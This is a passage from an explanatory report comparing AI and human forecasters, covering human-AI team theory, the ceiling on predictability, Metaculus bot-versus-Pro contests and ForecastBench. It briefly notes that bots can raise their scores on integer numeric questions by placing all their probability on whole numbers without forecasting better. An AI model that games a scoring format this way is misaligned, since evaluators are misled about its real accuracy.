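| Similar strengths: type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Similar strengths: average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Different strengths: type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Different strengths: type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Different strengths: average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Each member's average accuracy is the same in both halves of the table, and so are the weights. The team beats the algorithm only in the second half, where the doctor is much better than the algorithm on type 2. Even there, the team does worse on type 2 than the doctor would alone. Donahue and colleagues prove that any team that beats both of its members on average must do worse than the human on at least one type of case.

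Donahue and colleagues' result about equal weights seems to contradict Bates and Granger, who used the same weight for every forecast and still gained. The results differ because Donahue and colleagues assume that, on any one type of case, a team's error lies between its members' errors. This rules out the gain from opposite errors cancelling, as they did in the example of the 50% and 75% forecasts. That assumption is too strict for probabilities. An AI that is better than humans on every type of question can still benefit from averaging with them if their errors differ enough.

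In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) drop that assumption and suppose the team knows only that both members are well calibrated. The team must use a fixed rule to turn their two probabilities into a yes or a no. They prove that every such rule will sometimes be less accurate than the worse member, unless it always follows the same member. The team can safely switch to the other member only when that member is completely certain.

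A human's 95% confidence isn't enough reason to side with them when an AI disagrees, even if the human is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the human gives 95% to twenty events and nineteen happen. If the AI disagrees only about the one that didn't happen, siding with the human is wrong every time the two disagree. The team needs to know how accurate each one is when they disagree, which it can't learn from their separate records.

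This theorem matters less for forecasters because it applies to yes-or-no decisions. Under the Brier score, a plain average of the human and AI forecasts never does worse than the worse of the two, since the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors. But once AI is ahead, the comparison that matters is with the AI alone, and the average can still do worse than that.

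In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) give the condition for a human-AI team to beat both of its members. If the team never overturns an answer that both members share, it must be right more than half the time when it sides with the human against the AI, and also when it sides with the AI against the human. They checked seven sets of medical diagnoses, and the team beat both members in three. In those three, the clinicians had started out slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and clinicians who overrode it were wrong more often than right. In one study of knee scans, 202 overrides were right and 238 were wrong. Seven studies, some with simulated AI, can't establish a general pattern, but they suggest that people may lose much of the cyborg period that follows the crossover.

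### What differs between domains

People can also misuse an AI's forecast by counting the same evidence twice. A forecaster who has read a poll may become more confident when an AI agrees with her, even though the AI used the same poll. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a forecaster who always does this. The human and the AI each have some of the available clues, and the overlap *λ* is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues argue that *λ* stays roughly constant as AI improves, as long as new models draw on the same sources, so it depends mainly on the domain.

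The overlap decides which stages a domain goes through. In their example, the human's clues are worth as much as the background knowledge that everyone starts with:

- If *λ* is below 0.5, the human with AI does best until the AI is good enough to do better alone.
- If *λ* is between 0.5 and 0.75, a weak AI makes the human worse. The team does best only for a while around the crossover.
- If *λ* is above 0.75, the team is never best, and the domain goes straight from humans alone to AI alone.

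A human who discounted the shared clues correctly would always benefit from the AI, and the AI alone would never do better than the two together. In this model, the cyborg period ends because of how people use AI, and training them to use it better would extend it.

The model also gives reason to doubt that the correlation is stable, because *ρ* equals *λh*/*a* and so rises as the AI's errors shrink. If *λ* is 0.8, the human stops helping when human errors are about 1.12 times the AI's instead of 1.25 times, which halves the time between the crossover and the end of the cyborg period. But the AI can reach that point only by finding every clue that the human has. Someone with private information that the AI can't get can always improve the forecast, if the team uses that information properly.

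Private information is probably the most important difference between domains. Most of what people know about a national election is in polls and news reports that an AI can read too. But a sales manager may know about a promotion that the company hasn't announced, and a local doctor may notice an outbreak before any official report. This advantage can disappear quickly once someone writes the information down. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that retrieve company filings, news and outbreak reports. These sources can change an outlook before any effect shows up in the numbers.

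The length of the cyborg period depends as much on the speed of AI progress as on the correlation. The period lasts 4.5 years when *ρ* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.1, but 3.5 years when *ρ* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.4. Domains can also leave the cyborg period in a different order from the one in which AI overtakes humans. Suppose *g* is 0.2 in two domains, and AI overtakes human forecasters in the first today and in the second two years from now. If *ρ* is 0.5 in the first domain and 0.8 in the second, humans will stop improving the AI's forecasts about 3.5 years from now in the first and 3.1 years from now in the second.

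## How much room there is above the best humans

Unpredictable events limit how far AI can pull ahead of human forecasters. If the best humans already predict almost everything that can be predicted, AI can match them but can't do much better. But AI could keep improving for years after it passes them if they are still far from that limit.

The Brier score divides into two parts that correspond to this. Suppose the best possible forecast from the available information is *p*. A forecaster who answers *f* can expect a score of:

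*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

A forecaster's expected Brier score is the sum of the uncertainty that no one can remove and the forecaster's avoidable error. If an event has a 30% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average and someone who answers 40% scores 0.22. AI's lead over humans can't exceed the humans' average avoidable error.

A forecaster's record shows only the sum of the two parts. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that social systems are predictable only up to a limit, and that we don't yet know where that limit is.

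### The case for a plateau

The best-known prediction of a plateau is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human abilities come mostly from knowledge and tools, and that biology mainly limits people's speed. Speed lets machines dominate chess, but few real tasks depend on long, fast calculations. When a task does, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. They also think that forecasting has a high irreducible error and that trained humans are already close to it.

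Speed probably matters more in forecasting than this suggests, because it determines how much a forecaster can read. Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It answered in five minutes, for $8, and cited 212 sources. But a human team with several days may find the few sources that matter anyway, so the prediction depends mainly on the claim about irreducible error. Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate how large that error is, and they admit it's unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

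Many superforecasters seem to share their view. Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that human superforecasters tend to consider their work close to optimal. Schwarz expects AI to find many patterns that people can't see, but concedes there is no way to prove this. Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer.

### Football, baseball and films

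Some of the most useful data on this question is older than today's AI. In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) measured how much better prediction markets are than very simple methods, using more than 7,000 American football games, 19,633 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films. These subjects have mature markets and far more events than politics does.

For football, their crudest model gave the home team a 58% chance of winning every game. A slightly better one added half the difference between the two teams' recent winning rates. If the home team had won 75% of its last 16 games and the visitors 25%, the model gave the home team 83%. For films, the crudest model predicted the average takings, $8.1 million, for every film, and the better one used the number of screens showing a film and the number of web searches for it.

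| Method | Football: typical error in the final margin | Films: typical error in log revenue | The same, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crudest model | 14.5 points | 1.90 | 6.7 times too high or low |
| Simple model | 13.7 points | 0.69 | 2.0 times |
| Market | 13.3 points | 0.65 | 1.9 times |

The markets' errors were only 3% smaller than the simple model's for football and 6% smaller for films. In baseball, the two errors were equal to two decimal places. For football, Goel and colleagues also averaged the predictions of people in an online contest, and the average came within 1% of the market. They concluded that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

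Daniel Reeves still holds this view. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), Reeves compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather and expects AI to become only slightly better than the best humans over the next couple of years. But Reeves doesn't think this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's wider case that AI will remain a normal technology. Reeves thinks AI will eventually far surpass people at most things, and that forecasting is an exception, like Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

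The study shows that markets and simple models were about equally accurate, but both could still have been far from the limit if they missed the same things. Goel and colleagues checked whether the football market made consistent mistakes about particular teams, and found that correcting for team identity didn't improve its predictions. This rules out one obvious kind of avoidable error, but not subtler ones that an AI might find.

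### How far sport generalises

In August, Alexander replied to Reeves in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), putting the odds that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70 to 30. One argument is that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues want close games. They cap salaries and give weak teams a better choice of new players, which keeps many games near 50-50.

The football market scored about 0.04 Brier points better than someone who always answers 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, the Pros scored 0.13 points better than the same baseline. By this measure, they removed about three times as much uncertainty as the football market did, so the limit in sport can't apply to every domain.

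However, this comparison doesn't show how much of the Pros' lead comes from skill and how much from easy questions. Almost anyone can say that the United States is very unlikely to bomb Canada next month, and on a test with many such questions, everybody will score far better than a 50% guess. It would be more informative to compare the Pros with a simple model on the same questions, as Goel and colleagues did for the markets.

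Alexander also argues that the market's gain looks small only because of how people describe it. In football, accounting for the teams' quality cut the error by 0.8 points, and the market cut it by another 0.4, half as much. His argument is fair for football but not for films, where the numbers of screens and searches cut the error by 1.21 and the market cut it by only another 0.04, about a thirtieth as much.

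*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report from Bridgewater AIA Labs, gives more direct evidence of room for improvement. Its AI system did worse than the prices on heavily traded prediction markets, but combining the two did better than the prices alone. This couldn't happen if the prices already reflected everything predictable. The room may still be small. Of the 527 forecasters Dominus examined on ForecastBench, none demonstrably beat the market price they had seen.

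Some subjects may have far more room for improvement over the best humans than sport does. Alexander's example is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, which someone who understood AI and economics deeply enough might be able to answer almost with certainty. Forecasts of AI progress also seem to contain a lot of avoidable error. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One surprise proves little, but forecasters can correct for a bias that recurs every year.

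### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander then tries to guess how good an AI forecaster could get, using a scale on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 0. Always answering 50% scores −20, the best AI forecasters score about 30, the Pros score 35, and a perfect forecaster would score 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, scores somewhere between 40 and 50.

Each guess, or "anchor", assumes that AI's final lead over humans will be as large as some other known lead. To show what the scores mean, Alexander imagines a market price of 50% for an event that will happen, and estimates the average probability each AI would give.

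| AI's lead over the best humans is as large as | Ceiling | Average forecast when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The lead of markets over simple models in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety's lead over professional superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| The lead of chess engines over top players | 85 | 62% |

Alexander's chess anchor uses handicaps to estimate how far AI could surpass the best human forecasters. When computers first beat the world champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to cancel their advantage. It now takes about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three because the number may still be rising. Three pawns is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. In forecasting, Alexander treats this as three times the difference between Samotsvety and the Pros.

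If half of such events happen and the AI is well calibrated, an average forecast of 54% instead of 50% would lower the Brier score on these questions from 0.25 to 0.23. The other two anchors would lower it to 0.22 and 0.19.

The anchors are very rough, as Alexander acknowledges. Some of the scores are guesses from back-of-the-envelope calculations, partly done by AI. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from the team's own track-record page, which is partly an advertisement, and a reviewer thought 40 was more realistic. At a score of 40, Samotsvety's lead over the Pros shrinks from 15 points to 5, the second anchor drops from 65 to 45, and the third drops to between 50 and 55.

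Some of Alexander's readers objected that chess suits AI unusually well because programs can practise against themselves millions of times. Alexander reasonably answers that he uses chess only to gauge how far the best humans are from perfect play. But we can't infer the size of that gap in forecasting from its size in chess, because forecasting outcomes also depend on events that no amount of thought could reveal.

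### The same improvement in two domains

An AI can improve on human forecasters by the same proportion in two domains but seem to overtake them in only one. In this made-up example, the AI's forecast is half as far from the true chance as the human's in both domains.

| | Football game | Political event |
|---|---|---|
| True chance | 60% | 20% |
| Human forecast | 64% | 40% |
| AI forecast | 62% | 30% |
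| Irreducible part of the Brier score | 0.2400 | 0.1600 |
| Human's expected score | 0.2416 | 0.2000 |
| AI's expected score | 0.2404 | 0.1700 |
| AI's lead | 0.0012 | 0.0300 |
| Similar questions needed to detect the lead | About 1,070 | About 28 |

The last row shows how many questions it would take for the AI's average lead to reach twice its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in that average. For football, that would be about four seasons of games. Even a perfect forecaster would lead the human by only 0.0016.

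On a test of 100 questions in each domain, evaluators would probably report that AI was ahead in politics and level in football. Because humans had left less room for improvement in football, evaluators might wrongly conclude that it was harder for AI. Parity in a domain like this could last indefinitely. Crossovers that happened on the same day could therefore appear years apart in the data, and some might never appear.

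### Telling a plateau from continued gains

In July 2026, Alexander expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. AI scores were then rising by about 0.9 points a month. If they kept rising at that rate after matching the Pros' score of 35, they would reach 46 a year later and 56 after about 23 months. A ceiling at 56, the lowest anchor, might therefore not show up until almost two years after AI matched the Pros.

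We can't tell from the latest results which of the two is right. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots were 0.26 points per question behind the Pros, with no clear change since the spring. We should expect a gap close to zero around a crossover, whether or not a plateau follows.

A clear AI lead over the Pros on geopolitical questions that grew over several seasons would count against Narayanan and Kapoor. The humans would have to be current teams who discuss and update their forecasts, as Good Judgment argues. If the gap stayed near zero for several more seasons while new models kept improving at other tasks, that would look like a plateau.

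A plateau could have other causes, though, such as a shortage of good training data. One check is how far the forecasters disagree. Two forecasters with the same information who are both at the limit must give the same probability. If a human and an AI with the same information are 10 points apart, at least one of them is at least 5 points from the best forecast, even if their average scores are equal. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both may be making the same mistake. On the question about colds, FutureSearch's AI forecast 7%, a rival's forecast 8.8% and a human superforecaster forecast 5–10%. All three could have been near the limit, or they could have relied on the same incomplete evidence.

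Even a clear result might not end the argument, because the two sides disagree about how large a lead must be to matter. Alexander would be excited by an AI at the lowest anchor, which could improve a market's forecast by four percentage points. That anchor assumes a lead as large as the one in the 2010 study, and Goel and colleagues thought differences of that size were unlikely to matter for most political, policy or business decisions. Reeves also expects AI to become slightly better than the best humans. A final score near 56 would fit both Reeves's forecast and the low end of Alexander's, while a score near 85 would show that Reeves was wrong.

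## Live tournaments between bots and professional forecasters

Metaculus began running contests between bots and Pros in 2024, and the near-zero gap of summer 2026 is the latest result. These contests are the closest yet to a fair match between AI and the best human forecasters, because both sides answer the same open questions without seeing each other's answers.

### How the contest works

In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions. Metaculus also gave 99 of these, chosen at random, to ten Pros. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March.

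The bots could forecast only during the last hour and a half of the Pros' three-day window, so they may have had slightly fresher news but had far less time for research.

After the events, Metaculus picked its ten-bot team using the questions that only bots had answered. It merged each team's forecasts on a question into one, taking the median for yes-or-no questions. For numeric questions, each forecaster gave a probability distribution over possible values, and Metaculus averaged the distributions. The head-to-head score compares the two teams' merged forecasts.

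The Pros may have had help from AI. According to de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the Pros do this too, Metaculus is comparing AI alone with people who use AI, and the bots will have caught up with unaided Pros earlier than the scores indicate.

### Six contests in two years

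| Contest | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval | Clear Pro lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | No |

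A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, such as 49% where the Pros gave 60%. At the summer 2026 score, the bots would give 59.8% where the Pros gave 60%.

The gap did not close steadily. Over the first four contests the bots seemed to fall further behind, and extending a straight line through those four scores would have given about −30 for early 2026. In mid-2025 Metaculus saw "no clear trend emerging". The bots may not have got worse, since a constant gap of −15 would fit all four intervals.

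The bots' improvement by spring 2026 was almost 19 points, about four times its standard error, which is too large to be luck. The speed of the improvement is much less certain. The bots gained 11 points in almost two years counting from the first contest, but 20 points in little more than a year counting from their worst result. The second figure probably exaggerates their progress, because a team's worst result usually includes some bad luck. The series also has no score between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, so we can't tell whether the bots caught up gradually or suddenly in those months.

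Newer models and longer reasoning probably both contributed to the improvement. The ten best-placed outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later version. Metaculus also ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in every pair.

Bot makers also seem to have become better at building the program around the model. The best of Metaculus's simple bots came first in early 2025, second in the next contest, fourteenth that autumn and eighteenth in spring 2026. Part of this decline has other causes, because the field grew from 96 bots to 173 over the last three of those contests, and Metaculus keeps its bots unchanged for a whole season while other makers can switch to newer models. Its best bot in spring ran on GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten makers in the survey were using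 GPT-5.4.

Seven of the top ten bot makers in spring were hobbyists, so a good forecasting bot doesn't require a large company or secret data. This somewhat supports the argument that shared general-purpose models will lead AI to overtake human forecasters in every domain at once.

### How close the teams are

The summer contest had a p-value of 0.935, according to Wilson. If the teams were equal, luck alone would produce a gap of at least this size 93.5% of the time, which is different from a 93.5% chance that they are equal. The interval in the table, which is implied by the p-value, is wider than the one for spring. So although the summer score is closer to zero, it leaves more room for a real lead on either side.

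In the spring tournament, the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 questions. If each team had an even chance on every question, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The average scores were still nearly level because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Differences in confidence could produce this pattern. Suppose the Pros give 97% to the likelier outcome on every question and the bots give 92%. The Pros gain 5 points whenever the likelier outcome happens and lose 98 whenever it doesn't. If the less likely outcome happens on one question in twenty, the Pros win 95% of the questions, but the teams finish almost level. The choice between them in this example would depend on whether someone wanted the better forecast on a typical question, which favors the Pros, or feared being badly wrong, which favors the bots.

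### Yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numeric questions

In spring 2026, the bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on the other two types. The margins of error below are rough and are based on the assumption that scores vary as much within each type as they do overall.

| Question type | Questions in spring 2026 | Score, second quarter of 2025 | Score, spring 2026 | Margin of error, spring 2026 |
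|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | 63 | −14.8 | −2.51 | ±5 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | −32.9 | −5.02 | ±14 |
| Numeric | 27 | −23.2 | +3.47 | ±8 |

All three spring scores could easily be luck, and Metaculus advises readers not to give them much credence. The numeric score seems to rest on even fewer questions than the table suggests, covering 21 that allow any value in a range and leaving out six that allow only a limited set of values, such as whole numbers.

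The comparison with 2025 is more useful, because a lag is evidence for domain-by-domain overtaking only if it recurs. In mid-2025 the bots did worse on numeric questions than on yes-or-no questions, but by spring 2026 they did better on numeric questions. Multiple choice was their worst type in the first quarter of 2025, in mid-2025 and in spring 2026. This is the only lasting lag in these results, and the spring 2026 result depends on nine questions.

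Confirming a difference as large as the one between the numeric and yes-or-no scores would take about 75 questions of each type. At 27 numeric questions a season, reaching that number would require almost three seasons, and the bots may change a great deal in that time.

Bots' success on numeric questions could come partly from how they enter their forecasts. People draw theirs by clicking on a screen, while bots can submit a distribution of any shape. If a question asks how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, a bot can put all of its probability on whole numbers, which raises its score without making its forecast any better. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem. It also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so bots' very worst numeric answers don't lower their scores. The same rule applies to people,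 but careful human forecasters may be less likely to need it.

A single question type can also span several domains. Numeric questions, for example, can be about petrol prices or global temperatures. Metaculus lists 17 subject categories for the tournament, from elections to space, with an average of about six shared questions each, which is far too few to show which subjects AI has overtaken humans in. Alexander guessed in July that bots were very slightly better at finance and humans very slightly better at everything else, partly because a bot had beaten all the humans in Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest about finance. The higher numeric score weakly supports that guess if many of the numeric questions were economic.

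### Teams and individuals

In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot on the 99 shared questions, even though the two teams scored almost the same. The bots therefore seem to have gained more than the Pros from having their forecasts combined. This is probably because the Pros could read and discuss one another's forecasts, so each Pro's answer already drew on what the others knew. The bots worked separately, which left more individual errors for the median to cancel.

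Combining bots into teams helps only up to a point, however. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 in the same analysis. Larger teams did worse because they had to include weaker bots. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26. Whether AI has caught up therefore depends on which team we count, since the top ten have drawn level with the Pros but the full team is about as far behind as the top bots were in 2024.

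In summer, only four Pros finished above every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Individual rankings can shift a lot when scores are close, so this change can look much bigger than the one-point improvement in the team score. The best bot in spring averaged 20.5 points per question, and the ninth-best Pro averaged 20.6. If that bot had averaged 2.6 points more, only four Pros would have had a higher average, and the margin of error on its average was about 6 points.

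The spring ranking also rewarded answering more questions, because Metaculus ranked forecasters by their total points. Most of the Pros answered all 99 questions. Preseen-Chestnut, one of Preseen's bots, answered 71 and came fifteenth, although its average of 23.2 points was higher than that of six of the ten Pros. Ranking by totals makes sense, because a forecaster can easily get a high average by luck on a few questions. But nine Pros beat every bot partly because the Pros missed fewer questions, and a bot maker can fix that with better software.

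### The Metaculus Cup

Bots and humans also meet in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions. It is the most popular human tournament on the site, and Metaculus lets bots take part but doesn't give them prizes. The best AI finish improved in each of these four Cups:

| Cup | Best AI finish | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 8th | Mantic |
| Fall 2025 | 4th | Mantic |
| Spring 2026 | 3rd | Preseen |
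| Summer 2026 | 1st | Probably laertes |

In summer 2026, an AI won a seasonal Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). On 20 August, late in the season, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of the best-placed human, Ben Shindel, with 621. Bots held five of the top ten places, including fourth and fifth.

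AI systems can read much more than human forecasters can. De Neufville says Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travel. According to de Neufville, a language model can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. Many human entrants would not have time to research fifty questions this thoroughly.

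The percentage of people an AI beats in the Cup can be misleading. *A Watershed Moment for Machine Prescience* (2026) reports that Mantic outperformed 99% of its human competitors in the fall 2025 Cup. But most entrants in a Cup answer only some of the questions. Of more than 500 entrants that season, only 42 forecast on over three quarters of them. Mantic's fourth place among those 42 is about the top tenth, which is still very good but much less impressive than beating 99%.

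How strong a simpler bot looks also depends on whether it is compared with all participants or only regular ones. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130. It was also 33rd among the 54 regular participants, which put it in the lower half of that group.

Fifty questions are also too few to identify the best forecaster. On the 99 questions of the spring Pro contest, the top Pro's average score had a margin of error of about 6 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst Pro. With fifty questions, the margin would be about 9 points. The winner of a Cup is therefore usually both very good and lucky.

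The early results for summer 2026 show how quickly rankings change. When Alexander checked them in July, only two of the ten best humans from spring were in the top ten again. Two AI systems, Mantic's and laertes, were also there again, but Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th. Alexander called the spring result a statistical dead heat, although humans had taken the first two places, and the AI win that followed should be treated with the same caution.

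The number of strong bots also affects how often a bot wins. If ten humans and ten bots of equal skill entered a Cup, a bot would win half the time. Adding ten more equally good bots would raise that to two thirds, without any bot getting better. Part of the climb from eighth place to first could therefore come from more good bots entering. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing companies, is still cautious about Cup results and compares them to exhibition matches.

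In the Cup, unlike in the Pro contest, bots can also correct their forecasts using the community's, which Metaculus often shows participants on its public site while a question is still open. Human entrants can do the same. The Cup therefore measures how well entrants use everything available to them, including other people's judgment.

### What forecasters expected

Before the summer 2025 Cup ended, 127 forecasters on the Metaculus question *What will be the score ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025) expected the best bot to score about 82% as much as the top five participants. They gave it a 15% chance of outscoring those five. As the forecasters expected, the best bot scored less than the top five, finishing eighth.

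They were less successful after that. Fifteen forecasters on Metaculus expected Mantic to come eighth again in the fall 2025 Cup, with a likely range of fourth to twelfth, and it came fourth. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that a bot would win the summer Cup at 15%, and one did. One such surprise is only weak evidence of poor forecasting. But AI did better than the typical forecast both times, which fits the tendency to underestimate AI progress that Alexander describes.

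Forecasters were far more confident about the longer term. In July 2026 they gave a 95% chance that a bot would win a Cup before 2030, and one did about two months later. On a separate question, *AI system beat human pros in forecasting tournament by 2030?*, they gave a 98% chance that an AI would beat a team of human Pros, up from 95% the previous autumn.

The 98% is weaker evidence of AI's eventual superiority than it seems, because a single narrow win would settle the bet. If the bots and Pros were exactly equal and any lead counted as a win, the bots would win at least one of the next five contests 97% of the time. Showing that the bots had overtaken the Pros would take a lead too large to be luck, or smaller leads that recurred over several seasons.

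## ForecastBench and its two kinds of question

The Metaculus contests are too small to show whether AI overtakes humans at different times in different subjects. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is much larger. It has 500 questions every two weeks, of two kinds that are scored separately. In 2026 AI systems caught up with superforecasters on both kinds within about two months of each other. This may not show a single crossover, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and both they and the AI systems saw a market price before answering half of the questions.

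### How the benchmark works

Half of each round consists of dataset questions, which software generates from templates and regularly updated data series. One from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over the previous 360 days. The other half are market questions, which come from the platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. They usually concern one-off events, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date.

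ForecastBench averages a forecaster's scores separately for dataset questions and market questions, then weights the two averages equally. Dominus points out that the superforecasters' dataset average covers 521 resolved questions and their market average only 57. Each market question therefore counts about nine times as much as a dataset question in their overall score.

The institute publishes three leaderboards:

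| Board | Questions | Entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Dataset only | New submissions, usually about ten days after they enter |
| Tournament | Both kinds | Systems with any tools, training or combination of models, after 50 days |
| Baseline | Both kinds | Plain models without tools or market prices |

The superforecasters and today's AI systems answered different questions, so ForecastBench has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's:

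adjusted score = (*f* − *o*)² − (*m* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast, *o* is the outcome and *m* is the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 70% and a forecaster gave 80% to an event that happened, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09, or −0.05. A negative score means the forecast was more accurate than the market price.

Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates every forecaster's skill and every question's difficulty together. It compares forecasters who answered none of the same questions through others who share questions with both. For example, if the superforecasters beat an older AI system by 0.03 Brier points in 2024, and a new system beats that older one by 0.04 in 2026, the new system gets an estimated lead of 0.01 over the superforecasters.

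This could make the new system look better than it is, because the older model has less information about current events in 2026 than it had in 2024 and is easier to beat. ForecastBench limits the problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. But the comparison then depends on a chain of several models, and each link adds uncertainty.

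In the institute's simulations, rankings based on adjusted scores correlated at 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for rankings based on ordinary Brier scores. But a method that ranks a whole field well can still put two close competitors in the wrong order.

### Two crossings in 2026

An AI system had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench questions before, but only in a backtest on two rounds that had already resolved. It scored 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecaster median. *AI forecasting in 2026* doesn't accept such results as conclusive and calls for live tests, which the tournament board provides.

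On the live leaderboard in October 2025, superforecasters led on both kinds of question. They scored 0.081 overall, compared with 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In March 2026 the best AI systems still trailed superforecasters by 2.7 points on the Brier Index, a gap that Kučinskas and colleagues estimate equals a little over a year of AI progress.

AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July. By then, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board. Until shortly before, only a Google DeepMind system called green-tree had done so. The count of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks because every submission is compared with the same human score, which is extrapolated from 2024. If the extrapolation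 puts that score too low, many systems will seem to overtake humans at once.

On market questions, a system from Cassi AI first ranked above the superforecasters on 29 June, according to Dominus's reading of the leaderboard's history. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent evidence and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

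The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether the leading systems' overall scores differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI submissions, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of the differences is statistically significant, but the case for parity is stronger for Cassi than for the other three.

Cassi's lead on market questions could also easily be due to luck. By August, Cassi had a Brier Index of 76.6, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters. Dominus's error estimates imply a 95% range of roughly 73 to 81 for Cassi and 73 to 80 for the superforecasters. If the two were equally good, Cassi would lead by at least this much about a third of the time.

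More AI forecasts can't show whether Cassi's lead is real, because much of the uncertainty comes from the superforecasters having answered only 57 market questions. Even if we knew Cassi's accuracy exactly, we would need superforecaster forecasts on more than 750 market questions to confirm a lead this small. The institute says its results fit a tie with the superforecasters better than a lead over them, and may change as more questions resolve.

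A crossover counts only if AI stays ahead, and the margins between AI and human forecasters are too small to date one to within a couple of months on either kind of question. If the apparent dates are right, the two crossings are close enough together to count as one.

### Why data-heavy questions might fall first

Forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up a lot of data and calculating how often something has happened before, which language models can do quickly. For the question about riots, a program could count how often a 30-day total had exceeded the average of the preceding year. Because the question templates repeat, a developer could test the same method on thousands of past dates. Few people would do this much work for one question in a large batch.

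Good Judgment argues in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) that the 2024 superforecasters answered these questions without knowing what to expect, whereas AI developers can now study the question types and data sources in advance. It adds that nobody would have hired superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, since weather models do that. This is a good reason not to treat the dataset crossover as a landmark.

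The two kinds of question also overlap. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment calls these dataset questions "in market clothing", because sports and climate records help answer them. If many market questions are like this, the two crossings would fall close together, and we would learn little from either about forecasts of wars or political crises with few precedents.

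### Projections and expectations

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extended the trends for each kind of question separately as well as for the overall score.

| Score | Projected parity | 95% interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
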